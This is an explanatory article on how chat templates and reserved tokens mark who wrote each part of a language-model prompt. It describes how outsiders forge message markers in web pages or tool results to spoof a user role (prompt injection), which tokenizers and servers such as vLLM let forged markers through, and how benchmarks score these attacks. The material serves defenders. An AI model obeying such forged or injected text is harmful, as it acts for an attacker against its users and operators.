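# Chat templates and reserved tokens as a security boundary in language models

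## How a conversation becomes a sequence of tokens

A chat template is the set of formatting rules, often a small program, that turns the messages of a conversation into the single sequence of tokens a language model reads. A chat window shows separate messages, such as instructions from the company running the service, questions from a user, replies from the model, or the text of a web page the model requested. The model receives them all as one long row of numbers. In an ordinary chat model, the marks that the template adds to this row are the only explicit record of who wrote what.

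Those marks matter for security because models now work as agents that read email and web pages and then send messages, move money or change files. If text on a web page can pass for a message from the user, whoever wrote the page can give orders to the user's agent. Modern chat templates therefore build their marks from reserved tokens, which exist only for structure and which ordinary text should never produce.

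### Tokens, ids and vectors

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can receive, and a token's id is its number in that list. A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens and replaces them with their ids (encoding). It also turns ids back into text (decoding).

The Qwen2.5 edition of *Key Concepts*, which documents Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a tokenization method called byte-level byte pair encoding. It starts with the 256 possible values of a byte as the first tokens, then repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a longer token until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. The word "tokenization" with a space before it becomes two tokens, " token" and "ization". English text averages three to four characters per token. Because the single bytes stay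 in the vocabulary, the tokenizer can encode any text using ordinary tokens, including the characters of a message marker.

Merging gives Qwen 151,643 ordinary tokens. The developers then add reserved tokens by hand. Qwen2.5 has 22 of them: one ends a document, two open and close chat messages, two enclose tool calls, and the rest are for images and code. Ids start at zero, so the ordinary tokens end at 151,642 and the reserved tokens have higher ids. Other vocabularies put their reserved ids elsewhere. In an example from Mistral AI, the tokenizer encodes the user message "Hello, how are you?" as nine ids, with the reserved ids 1, 3 and 4 around the ordinary ones.

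Each token id picks out one row of a large table. That row, the token's embedding vector, is a long list of numbers adjusted during training, and the model calculates with these numbers rather than with the id. Two tokens that look alike on the page can have quite different vectors. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a message-opening token gets its vector in an unusual way, by appearing at every genuine message boundary during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant.

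### One conversation, stage by stage

An application usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation lists three common roles: "system" for directions about how the model should behave, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's own. Applications that use tools add a "tool" role for results, and some model families also have a "developer" role. The template writes out each message in order, with its markers and role.

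Suppose the user's first message is "Hello assistant". A discussion of the Qwen3-8B model on Hugging Face prints the ids that result. The template and tokenizer turn this one message into seven tokens:

| Piece of the sequence | Token id | Kind |
|---|---:|---|
| Marker that opens a message | 151644 | reserved |
| "user" (the role) | 872 | ordinary |
| Line break | 198 | ordinary |
| "Hello" | 9707 | ordinary |
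| " assistant" | 17847 | ordinary |
| Marker that closes a message | 151645 | reserved |
| Line break | 198 | ordinary |

To get a reply, the template ends the sequence with the opening of an assistant message, which consists of the opening marker, token 77091 for "assistant", and a line break. The model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In this example, the reply is "Hello user" (ids 9707 and 1196), followed by the closing marker.

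The role word is an ordinary token, and only the reserved id in front of it makes it a label. The tokenizer would produce the same id, 872, for the word "user" at the start of a line in an email.

Suppose a user asks when a certain museum opens on Sundays, and the application offers the model a tool for fetching web pages. The template describes the tool in a system message at the front of the sequence. The model responds with a tool call, which in Qwen3 is a small structured record that names the function and its arguments, placed between an opening and a closing tool-call marker. As Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains, the model only requests the call. The application has to run it and append the result to the message list with the role "tool".

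The template then renders the whole list again, now including the museum's web page. The current edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes tool results in the Qwen3 format as "special user messages". The page's text therefore follows the same three ids as the user's greeting (151644, 872, 198), and a further pair of markers, one before the tool's output and one after, distinguishes it from the greeting. The template then adds the closing marker and the opening of a new assistant message, and the model generates its reply.

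The text between the two tool-response markers is an untrusted span, a part of the prompt that an outsider may have written. It is in the same token sequence as the system message and the user's question. Whoever wrote the page could have typed the characters of a message marker into it.

### The same characters, encoded two ways

In that case, the tokenizer determines what the model receives. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) demonstrates this with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model whose template marks the assistant's messages with the word "assistant" between vertical bars and angle brackets. By default, the tokenizer encodes that string as the single id 32001. With one option changed, it encodes the same string as six ordinary ids: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958. Both versions decode to identical text.

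The six-id version is a split encoding. With it, the server can reserve id 32001 for markers that the template writes and encode the same characters as ordinary tokens when they appear in a message. Willison added that many implementations failed to do this.

A text log of a conversation doesn't show which tokens the model received. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Qwen3, whose twelve-character opening marker can be encoded as one token or six. An attacker controls only the characters, and the server assigns the token ids. The request, the served text and the audit log show the same string in both cases, so anyone auditing such a system needs to look at the ids.

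### Prompt injection, and why roles are worth forging

An outsider can forge a marker that imitates a real message boundary and use it for prompt injection, a broader kind of attack in which instructions are hidden in content that a model was only meant to read as data. Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, starting from an example by Riley Goodside. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt.

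In that example, the text to translate was part of the request. When the instruction comes in through a document, a web page or a tool result, security writers call it indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the system. For instance, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

Early chat models learned to follow instructions but not whose instructions to follow. Developers have since trained them on an instruction hierarchy, a rule that instructions from more trusted roles override those from less trusted ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual order, in which the developer's instructions override the user's, and the user's override any instructions in a tool's output. A model that follows the rule should read the hidden line in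 the CV without obeying it and continue screening.

But the hierarchy works only if the model identifies roles correctly. Role confusion occurs when a model attributes text to a source other than its labelled one. Role spoofing is a prompt injection that exploits this confusion by imitating a more trusted role. Many older injections try to make the model forget or override the hierarchy, whereas role spoofing, as Edelman and colleagues describe it, exploits the hierarchy. The tool result contains what looks like a new user message, and a model that mistakes it for one obeys it because obeying the user is correct. Training the model better in whom to obey doesn't protect against role spoofing, and may make a convincing forgery more effective.

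### The comparison with SQL injection

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, called turning marker strings in user input into reserved ids "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". An application is open to SQL injection when it builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who types the right characters can then end the data early and begin a command.

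The comparison with SQL injection works well for the tokenizer. The standard defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database engine cannot execute the data as a command. Encoding the template's markers as reserved ids and everything else as ordinary tokens separates them in a similar way, and ordinary software can do this the same way every time.

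The comparison with SQL injection fails at the model, because a database parser follows fixed rules that programmers wrote, while a language model learns its rules from examples and nobody can look up whether it learned the intended ones. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, claimed to know how to beat SQL injection but not how to beat prompt injection reliably. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison dangerous, arguing that a language model has no inherent notion of data or instruction, "only ever 'next token'", and that a complete cure like the parameterised query may never exist.

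Taken literally, David C's claim slightly understates what reserved tokens do. If only the server can write id 151644, the sequence reliably distinguishes one message from the next. The conclusion still holds, because nothing forces the model to use that distinction.

So the boundary needs two conditions to hold together:

1. Only the server can produce reserved ids. No text from outside, whatever characters it contains, may turn into one.
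2. The model takes roles only from reserved ids. Text that merely looks like a marker, or merely sounds like a user, must not change who the model treats as the sender.

Neither condition is enough alone. If outsiders can produce reserved ids, even a model that reads the markers perfectly will treat a forged marker as real, because the two have the same id. If the model also responds to how a marker looks or to the style of the text, split encoding removes only one of the attacker's advantages. An engineer can establish the first condition by inspecting the code and the ids, but can assess the second only by testing the trained model's behaviour or measuring its internals.

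### Why reading roles should be easy

In principle the second condition asks very little of a model. To find out who sent a piece of text, look back to the latest reserved marker that opens a message and read the role after it. (In a format like Qwen3's, where a tool result also opens with the word "user", the model has to check for the tool-response marker too.)

Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can follow this rule with just two layers. Each layer uses attention, a mechanism that scores the earlier positions in the sequence and copies information mainly from those that score highest. In the proof's first layer, every position looks at the token just before it and records whether that token was a real opening marker. In the second layer, while the model writes its reply, each position *j* gets the score

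score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*n* + *s*).

Here *n* is 1 if the token at position *j* is the word "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise, and *s* is 1 if a real opening marker comes right before that token. The term κ*j* favours later positions. β equals 2κ*T*, where *T* is the maximum sequence length.

A role word directly after a real marker therefore scores 2β plus its bonus for lateness. Every other position scores at most β plus its own bonus, and since that bonus can never exceed κ*T*, which is half of β, a stray "user" in the middle of a web page cannot catch up however late it comes. The same goes for a "user" that follows a forged marker in split encoding, because its *s* is 0. The header of the model's own reply loses as well, since "assistant" is not one of the role words that count towards *n*. Among the real headers the latest one wins, and the model reads off the sender of the message it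 is answering. (The full proof also allows for a first layer that attends slightly to the wrong tokens.)

A small change to the construction shows why a model might fail to learn this. Edelman and colleagues add a term for forged markers, with a weight that runs from 0, where the model ignores them, to 1, where it treats them like real ones. In a conversation without forged markers, that term is zero everywhere, so the model computes the same numbers whatever the weight, and training on such conversations doesn't favor any value. A model can also do well on this data without using the markers, because short requests mostly come from users and structured records mostly come from tools. The proof doesn't establish which rule a model will learn, but role spoofing worked to some degree on every model the team tested.

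### How researchers count successful attacks

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), one of two benchmarks that recur in this field, combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 cases. In each case, the model receives a single tool result with an instruction planted in it. The attack succeeds if the model then calls the attacker's tool. If the aim is to steal data, the model must both fetch the data and send it away.

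*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. It started with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Ordinary code then checks the environment, for example to see whether money moved, so the evaluation doesn't rely on a second language model that the injection might also hijack.

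InjecAgent and AgentDojo both report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model carries out the injected instruction. InjecAgent's main figures exclude replies that the scoring program could not interpret from the denominator, whereas AgentDojo counts every case. A low rate can have causes unrelated to security. Debenedetti and colleagues found the more capable models of 2024 easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instruction. Other models have low rates because they refuse harmful requests regardless of who makes them.

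To test role boundaries, Edelman and colleagues therefore add a control in which the real user asks for the same thing. If a model carries out 30% of the instructions when they are injected and 30% when they come from the user, the injected text has worked as well as a real user message.

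## How model families mark roles, and how to choose

A chat format sets part of the boundary between roles before anyone builds an application on the model. It determines which markers the server must prevent outside text from forging, which senders the model can tell apart, and how close a tool's output is placed to the user's words. Most format changes since 2023 added a feature, such as tool calls or separate reasoning, and a few also made markers harder to forge.

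### From written labels to reserved tokens

The simplest format puts the speaker's name in front of each message, as a play script does. LlamaEdge's *chat-prompts* collection includes a format like this for a variant of Code Llama, Meta's programming model. Each message begins with "Source:" followed by the role. Such labels need no change to the vocabulary, and a model trained on plenty of dialogue can already continue them. But if labels are the only marks, a user who types the same words produces the same tokens as the template.

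Meta's Llama 2 and the first Mistral models instead put the user's text between an opening and a closing instruction tag in square brackets. Llama 2 nested the operator's instructions in a second pair of tags inside the first user message. These tags rarely appear in ordinary writing, but they are plain text, so anyone can type them.

OpenAI had published an alternative, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), a few months before Llama 2 came out. The newsletter Asimov's Addendum dates its documentation to March 2023. The Qwen3 greeting in the previous section follows ChatML's layout, which puts a reserved token at each end of the message and writes the role as an ordinary word.

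*openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023), a GitHub user's copy of OpenAI's description, shows the same conversation in two notations. One is a list that keeps each reserved token separate from the text. The other is a single string with the markers written out. OpenAI labelled the string "unsafe" and warned that it inherently allows injection through user input containing marker syntax, "similar to SQL injections". Once the markers and the user's words are in one string, the software that encodes it has no record of who wrote which characters.

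Developers used the string form anyway. In Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide to an early GPT-3.5 model on the Azure cloud, customers assemble the string themselves. Microsoft advised them to stop end users from including special tokens, but the guide's sample function pastes each message's sender and text into the string without checking either.

OpenAI saw ChatML as a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections" because its markers make the source of each piece of text explicit. In the same document, however, OpenAI reported that it had trained its models on only a few system messages, so they paid much more attention to examples in user messages. The format could therefore label a message as the operator's even though the model had not yet learned to give that label much weight.

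Mistral AI replaced its text tags with reserved tokens, which it calls control tokens, in version 2 of its tokenizer. *Control Tokens* gives three reasons for the change. First, every user message needed two tags, and a text tag could take three tokens, while a control token takes one. Second, text tags can cause boundary problems, in which the tokenizer splits characters in a way the model didn't see in training and the model's predictions get worse. Third, a user could type the tags into a message and break the template. Mistral therefore created markers that do not occur in text, "existing only as a token ID".

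That last property depends on the encoding software as well as the vocabulary. Willison (2024) printed the start of the vocabulary from Mistral's own library, and the instruction ids had the bracketed tags as their names. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* also includes templates that write the markers out as text. Users cannot produce the markers as long as the software inserts the ids directly and never converts those names to ids when they appear in a message. Mistral released no downloadable model with version 2, so the change did not reach the public until version 3, which came with models such as Mistral 7B v0.3.

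### Role names and the missing system message

In ChatML, an ordinary line break ends the role name. Meta's *Llama 3* describes a format that marks the start and end of the name with two reserved header tokens. The name is still an ordinary word, so new roles are easy to add. The original Llama 3 had the roles "system", "user" and "assistant". For Llama 3.1, Meta added a role for tool results by writing "ipython" between the existing header tokens, as Meta's *Llama 3.1* explains. Meta's *Llama 4* renames the header tokens but keeps the word "ipython".

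Gemma, Google's open-weight family (models whose weights anyone can download), marks turns much as ChatML does but began with only two roles, "user" and "model". Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* has developers put the operator's instructions at the start of the first user message. The markers then don't show the model where the operator's instructions end and the user's request begins, so an instruction hierarchy that ranks the operator above the user can't use them to tell the two apart.

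Early Mistral formats had the same gap. Mistral's library joined the system prompt to the first user message in version 1 and, by default, to the last one in versions 2 and 3. Mistral and Google have since closed the gap. Mistral AI's *mistral_common.tokens.tokenizers.base* lists reserved tokens that mark the start and end of a system prompt, and describes version 7 as improving system prompts. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces a system role.

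The format that DeepSeek documents for its V4 models has no role names. One reserved token marks the start of a user turn, and another marks the start of an assistant turn. The system prompt has no marker of its own. It is the text between the token that starts the sequence and the first user token, so the model can recognise it only by its position.

### Markers for tools and reasoning

Once models began to call tools and reason at length before answering, chat formats had to mark more than who was speaking. Mistral AI's *Tool Calling* describes reserved tokens, all introduced with version 2, for the list of available tools, the model's calls and the results. Qwen kept ChatML and added two pairs of markers, one around tool responses inside user messages, as in the museum example, and one around the model's reasoning. DeepSeek V4 also puts tool results in a user turn, but encloses them in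 text tags that are not in its list of special tokens.

Gemma 4 has three pairs of reserved tokens for tools: one for definitions, one for calls and one for responses. The response goes inside the model's own turn, directly after the call. Another reserved token works as a quotation mark around every string value in this structured data, so braces, commas and ordinary quotation marks inside a value count as literal text. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that DeepSeek builds its tool-call tags around a dedicated token because nested quotations often break calls written in JSON, a common notation for structured data. Both tokens mainly prevent malformed calls. Gemma's quotation token could also help contain untrusted text, as long as that text cannot be tokenized into the quotation token's id.

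OpenAI's Harmony format, published in 2025 with the open-weight gpt-oss models, separates the model's output by purpose. A message has a start token, a header, a token that opens the content, the content and an end token. The header names a role and, for the model's own messages, one of three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for function calls and remarks that introduce them, and "final" for the answer. An application can therefore tell reasoning from the text it should show the user.

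Harmony also splits the old system role in two. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the system message sets the reasoning effort, background facts such as the knowledge cutoff, and the built-in tools. A new developer role carries the application's instructions and, in OpenAI's example, the functions the application defines. Asimov's Addendum points out that a message a programmer labels "system" in the usual interface reaches the model as a developer message, and that the programmer mostly can't control the real system message. The markers can thus distinguish messages from the company that runs the model from those of the company that builds on it.

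Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face presented in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (August 2026), uses a format that resembles Harmony. The model addresses each message to itself, a tool or the user. The setup instructions in vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B* warn that the reasoning and the answer run together if the server strips the special tokens before it parses the reply.

Liquid AI's LFM3 uses the ChatML pattern, with a separate "tool" role and reasoning markers. Qwen 3.8 switched from JSON to XML-style tags for tool calls, according to nrrso's *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, a modified version of the official template. The official template also keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt by default, whereas Qwen3 normally dropped it after each round.

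The table compares the main formats in rough order of release.

| Format | Boundary marker | Reserved token? | Role name in ordinary text? | System role? | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Instruction tags | No | No, the tags imply the user | Text tags inside the first user message | No set form |
| Mistral V1 | Instruction tags | No | No, the tags imply the user | No | No set form |
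| ChatML v0 | Message start and end | Yes | Yes | Yes | No set form |
| Mistral V3 | Instruction start and end | Yes | No, the tokens imply the user | No | Own pair of reserved tokens |
| Llama 3.1 | Header start and end, end of turn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own role, "ipython" |
| Gemma 3 | Turn start and end | Yes | Yes | No | No set form |
| Qwen3 | Message start and end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Markers inside a user message |
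| Harmony | Message start, content start, message end | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus a developer role | Own message, headed by the tool's name |
| Gemma 4 | Turn start and end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reserved tokens inside the model's turn |
| DeepSeek V4 | User token, assistant token | Yes | No, the token is the role | Unmarked text at the start | Text tags inside a user turn |
| LFM3 | Message start and end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own role, "tool" |

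### One exchange in three formats

Suppose the operator tells the model to be a helpful assistant, and a user asks for the temperature in London. The model calls a weather tool, which returns 15 degrees and sunshine, and passes this on to the user. The next table lists what Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4 put between these pieces of text. Reserved tokens are described by their function in italics, and ordinary text is in quotation marks. The table leaves out line breaks, tool definitions and reasoning markers.

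| Position | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek V4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operator's instruction | *start of text*, *header start*, "system", *header end* | *start of sequence* | *turn start*, "system" |
| Before the user's question | *end of turn*, *header start*, "user", *header end* | *user* | *turn end*, *turn start*, "user" |
| Before the tool call | *end of turn*, *header start*, "assistant", *header end* | *assistant*, then an opening tag that contains the *tool-markup* token | *turn end*, *turn start*, "model", *tool-call start* |
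| Before the weather report | *end of turn*, *header start*, "ipython", *header end* | a closing tag that contains the *tool-markup* token, *end of assistant turn*, *user*, an opening tool-result tag in ordinary text | *tool-call end*, *tool-response start* |
| Before the answer | *end of turn*, *header start*, "assistant", *header end* | a closing tool-result tag in ordinary text, *assistant* | *tool-response end* |
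| After the answer | *end of turn* | *end of assistant turn* | *turn end* |

The weather report is the untrusted span, and each of the three formats attributes it to a different sender. Llama 3.1 puts it in a new message with its own role, so the model only has to find the latest header to identify the source.

In DeepSeek V4, the last role token before a tool's output is the same one that precedes the user's question, so only a text tag separates the tool from the user. If a tool's output contained the characters of the closing tag, the markers would not distinguish the rest of that output from the user's own text. A server for this format therefore has to neutralise those characters in tool results as well as keep reserved token ids out of them.

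Gemma 4 does not end the model's turn before a tool result, so the latest turn marker before the result is still "model". A model that relied on turn markers alone would treat the result as its own output. It must also use the tool-response token to tell them apart. Because the tokens around the result are reserved, a correctly built server can prevent a web page from producing the closing token.

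### Choosing a format

Most teams deploy a model that someone else trained, and its chat format comes with it. Departing from that format lowers quality. Asimov's Addendum cites scores for Llama 2 of 53.1% with its chat template and 46.29% without it. Departing from the format can also break an agent. In *Fix tool result format*, a note attached to a code change, a developer describes sending tool results to Qwen under a "tool" role. Qwen had not been trained on that role, so it ignored the results and kept repeating the same call. Because these teams get their format by choosing a model, the documented format belongs among their criteria for that choice.

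A team that fine-tunes a base model has more freedom. Google allows any scheme of control tokens for its pretrained Gemma models, as long as training and later use follow the same scheme. The team then faces the same four decisions that the model families have settled in different ways.

Text tags work with any tokenizer and need no new embedding vectors, which is convenient for an experiment or a small fine-tuning run. For a model that will read email or web pages, this convenience doesn't justify choosing them over reserved ids. A server can refuse to produce a reserved id from outside text, but it can protect text tags only by altering or rejecting messages that contain them, including harmless ones such as a programmer's question about the template.

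More reserved tokens also mean more to protect, because every token with a trained function needs the same protection as the message boundaries. DeepSeek V4 has several that trigger side tasks, such as writing search queries or deciding whether to fetch a web address. If a user's message could produce one of these tokens, the user might switch the model into a task the operator never requested.

If a template writes role names as ordinary words instead of reserved tokens, developers can add a role without changing the vocabulary, as Meta did with "ipython". But the role is then a text field, and a server that copies it from a client's request, as Microsoft's sample function did, lets the client write anything directly after a genuine opening marker. Servers can prevent this by accepting only roles on a fixed list.

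A dedicated token for each role removes the separate role field and, in principle, makes the model's task easier. In the construction by Edelman and colleagues, the first transformer layer only connects a role word with the marker before it. If one token carries both pieces of information, the model can skip that step. Whether the model learns to rely on the token depends on training, not on the format. Adding a role also takes more work, since each new role needs its own token id and enough training examples for the model to learn what the token means.

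A format needs at least as many roles as the application has levels of trust. Gemma 3's format could not separate the operator from the user. This matters a great deal for a customer service agent that must keep its rules when a customer asks it to drop them, but hardly at all for a private assistant whose owner is both operator and user. Harmony's developer role is useful when different companies host the model and build the application.

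However, a role that the model wasn't trained on only looks like a boundary. Some coding agents send developer messages, which the official Qwen 3.8 template doesn't accept. The modified template merges the leading system and developer messages into one system block. The agent then works, but anyone who expected the model to rank the two differently loses that distinction without an error message. DeepSeek has a developer role for an internal search pipeline, and its public interface rejects messages that use it, which is less convenient than merging them but easier to reason about.

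The safest default is to give tool results their own role, because tool output is usually the least trusted text in the prompt and the user's turn is among the most trusted. If tool results go in the user's turn or the model's turn instead, only the markers around them separate them from the rest of that turn. Putting them in the model's turn does have a practical advantage, since the model can carry on where it stopped. A team that inherits either arrangement should at least check that the markers around tool results are reserved tokens.

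Published scores do not show how much the placement of tool results matters. Hugging Face's launch article for Muse Glimmer lists attack success rates on Siren AgentDojo: 25.6% for Gemma 4 31B, 28.4% for Muse Glimmer and 40.3% for Qwen3.6 27B. Qwen puts tool results in user turns and had the highest rate, which is consistent with the concern about that placement. But Gemma puts them in the model's own turn and had the lowest rate, and the models differ in training as well as format. A fair test would train the same model on different formats and change nothing else.

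Reasoning raises a similar problem when an application feeds it back to the model. Google tells developers to strip Gemma 4's reasoning from earlier turns, but for long-running agents it recommends summarising the reasoning and returning it as standard text. Google prescribes no format for this. The summary may contain material from a web page the model has read. If the application puts the summary in a system or user message, that material gets a more trusted label than it had originally.

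### What developers disclose

OpenAI stopped documenting changes to ChatML in August 2023, five months after publishing the format, and later removed the definition from its Python repository. When a user asked on OpenAI's forum whether the definition would return, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that there were no current plans. By then, developers of open-weight models had widely adopted ChatML, and many continued to extend the version they knew.

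Other companies published more. In April 2024, Willison noted that Mistral's library contained the full logic for encoding conversations and tools, while users of OpenAI's interface had to guess how many tokens those features used. Less than two weeks later, in *Llama 3 prompt formats* (2024), he called Meta's page the clearest documentation of a prompt format so far.

OpenAI reversed course with Harmony, and the timing suggests that it did so because it was releasing model weights. People who download a model have to format its prompts themselves or use software that does, so it is hard to release the weights and withhold the format. DeepSeek's V4 release has no template in Jinja, the usual templating language, but it includes Python scripts that do the same job, with test cases. It is less certain how closely Harmony matches the format of OpenAI's closed models. Asimov's Addendum calls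 the two very similar, but its evidence is OpenAI's remark that Harmony mimics the Responses API. That API is the interface programmers see, and the tokens behind it could differ.

Google publishes the complete Gemma 4 format, including the tokens for tool results and reasoning. Those tokens are specific to Gemma's tokenizer, so the page can't be used as a specification for Gemini, Google's closed family. Anthropic had not released a tokenizer when Willison wrote in April 2024. After Harmony came out, Asimov's Addendum still listed Anthropic among the leading developers that did not disclose their chat templates. Anthropic's documentation did, however, warn that changing the length of the model's reasoning invalidates cached prompts.

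Keeping markers secret helps security somewhat, because an attacker who doesn't know a marker can't imitate it precisely. But every customer of a model gets the same markers, so a single leak exposes every customer. If a server already keeps reserved ids out of untrusted text, secrecy only makes imitations in ordinary tokens less exact, and it does nothing against text that copies a user's style without any marker.

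Secret templates cause problems for customers. For example, OpenAI's hosted reasoning models place the reasoning effort at the front of the prompt. Asimov's Addendum found this by testing because it knew of no documentation. Changing that setting late in a 120,000-token conversation forces the server to process everything again, when cached tokens could have cost as little as a tenth of the normal price. The problem is harder for security teams, because a customer who sends a list of messages to a closed model and gets text back never sees the token ids, and has to trust the provider that a marker typed by a user doesn't become a real one.

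## Encoding untrusted text without reserved tokens

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own server doesn't have to trust a provider, because the team's software produces the token ids. That software can add the template's markers to the messages and then encode the result, or it can encode the messages first and add the markers afterwards. Whether a marker typed by an outsider becomes a real one depends mainly on this order.

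### Two ways to build a prompt

Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* contrasts two ways to encode a request. Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many developers use to run open models, converts the request to a string and then to token ids. Mistral's own library, mistral-common, converts the request directly to token ids.

The string pipeline has three steps:

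1. The template writes the whole conversation into one string, with the markers spelled out in characters.
2. The tokenizer searches the string for the written form of each reserved token and replaces every match with the reserved id.
3. The tokenizer splits the text between the matches into ordinary tokens.

The search in step 2 is the weak point because it replaces a marker from a web page just as it replaces one from the template.

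Since version 2 of Mistral's tokenizer, mistral-common has avoided that search:

1. The library encodes the text of each message separately, as ordinary text.
2. It takes the markers directly as ids, without spelling them out.
3. It joins the lists of ids: the start of the sequence, the marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, the marker that closes the turn, the reply, and so on.

Suppose a user of Qwen3 types "Hello" and then, without a space, the twelve characters of the opening marker. With the ids from the earlier greeting, the two pipelines would give the model these sequences:

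| Pipeline | Ids the model receives |
|---|---|
| Render to a string, then encode | 151644, 872, 198, 9707, **151644**, 151645, 198 |
| Encode separately, then insert markers | 151644, 872, 198, 9707, *six ordinary ids*, 151645, 198 |

The string pipeline has opened a new message in the middle of the user's text. With separate encoding, the only reserved ids in the sequence are the two the server inserted.

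Encoding messages separately doesn't help if the markers are ordinary text. For version 1 of the tokenizer, mistral-common encoded each message separately, but it put the instruction tags around the user's text before encoding, so a user could forge the tags by typing them.

Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* uses the string pipeline in its examples, rendering a chat into a string with the library's `apply_chat_template` method and then passing the whole string to the tokenizer. The method can also return ids directly, and Willison recommended it in 2024, assuming it would handle markers in messages correctly, though he wanted confirmation. Mistral AI's description gives little reason to assume that it does. Returning ids directly saves the developer a step, but the library still builds a string first.

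Moving a model from one pipeline to the other can also change how harmless prompts are encoded. SentencePiece, the tokenizer software behind Mistral's early models, puts a space in front of each piece of text it encodes, so encoding pieces separately adds spaces that a string template has to reproduce. Mistral AI says that users of its first models noticed inconsistencies and got better results from templates with different spacing. Its later Tekken tokenizer, based on OpenAI's tiktoken library, doesn't add these spaces. A team that changes pipelines should compare the token ids for ordinary conversations before testing hostile ones.

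### Karpathy's warning and the vLLM findings

In August 2024, Karpathy used the Llama 3 tokenizer's default settings to encode a short string that a user could have typed. The tokenizer added a start-of-text token (id 128000) at the front and converted the end-of-text marker in the string to its reserved id, 128001.

Karpathy recommended two options in the Hugging Face tokenizer. `add_special_tokens=False` stops the tokenizer from adding tokens such as the one at the start of the text, and `split_special_tokens=True` makes it encode marker text as ordinary tokens. The program should then insert the reserved ids itself. He understandably found the names confusing. Hugging Face's example for Transformers v5 uses `add_special_tokens=False` when it encodes the rendered chat, but that option has no effect on markers inside a message.

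More broadly, he recommended that encoding functions never look for reserved tokens in strings, and he would have removed the feature "entirely and forever". He guessed that about half of existing code had bugs related to the issue. A major server program still had the fault he described a year or more later.

Zhan and colleagues tested version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve open models. They placed six chat and tool markers in user messages and in tool results, and every marker reached the model as its reserved id in both cases. The finding for tool results matters more, because a stranger with no account on the system may have written that text. On three of the four model families the team studied, most of the forged template's success depended on those ids.

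Marker text can also crash a server. Models that accept images and video use reserved tokens as placeholders for them. MITRE's vulnerability entry *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.6.1 until its fix in 0.20.0. If a text-only prompt spelled out such a placeholder, vLLM looked for image data that didn't exist, which could crash the process running the model. OSV's database entry *vLLM* (2026) rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, entirely for loss of availability. Neither entry mentions role markers, so the fix doesn't prove that vLLM now treats those as ordinary text.

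### What the libraries do by default

tiktoken has the strictest default of the common libraries. Its `encode` function raises an error if the text contains the written form of a reserved token, because such tokens "can be used to trick a model". A developer who wants split encoding can call `encode_ordinary` instead. In the library's own example, the end-of-text marker then becomes seven ordinary ids, whereas a call that explicitly allows it as a reserved token returns the single id 50256.

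The first fix listed in the error message is to allow the token as a reserved one, which is correct only for text from the template. If a developer does this for user text to stop a crash in production, users can insert reserved tokens that the error would have blocked.

Transformers still uses the default that Karpathy criticised. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, the reference for version 5.8.1, lists `split_special_tokens` as `False` by default and warns that passing the option affects the tokenizer's internal state. For a server that handles both trusted and untrusted text, keeping two copies of the tokenizer is therefore safer than switching the option back and forth on one. Even when set to `True`, the option leaves some tool-protocol tokens whole, because it applies only to tokens that the tokenizer's configuration declares special.

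vLLM's behaviour depends on the model. The source code of version 0.16.0 shows that vLLM passes chats for its Mistral tokenizer to a mistral-common backend as a list of messages. Two models on the same server can therefore go through different pipelines, and a test on a Mistral model says nothing about a Qwen model.

torchtune, PyTorch's library for fine-tuning, wraps tiktoken but switches off the error. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken*, the wrapper encodes any special token as regular text. A comment warns developers to call it only on strings without special tokens. If someone passes it a complete rendered conversation, the template's own markers also become ordinary text, and the model loses its real message boundaries.

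| Software | Marker text in a message, by default | What to use for untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| tiktoken | Error | `encode_ordinary` |
| Transformers 5.8.1 | Reserved id | `split_special_tokens=True`, on the untrusted text alone |
| vLLM 0.11.0 | Reserved id, for all six markers tested | Encode the prompt outside vLLM and submit the ids |
| mistral-common, version 2 onwards | Ordinary tokens | The default |
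| torchtune's tiktoken wrapper | Ordinary tokens | The default |

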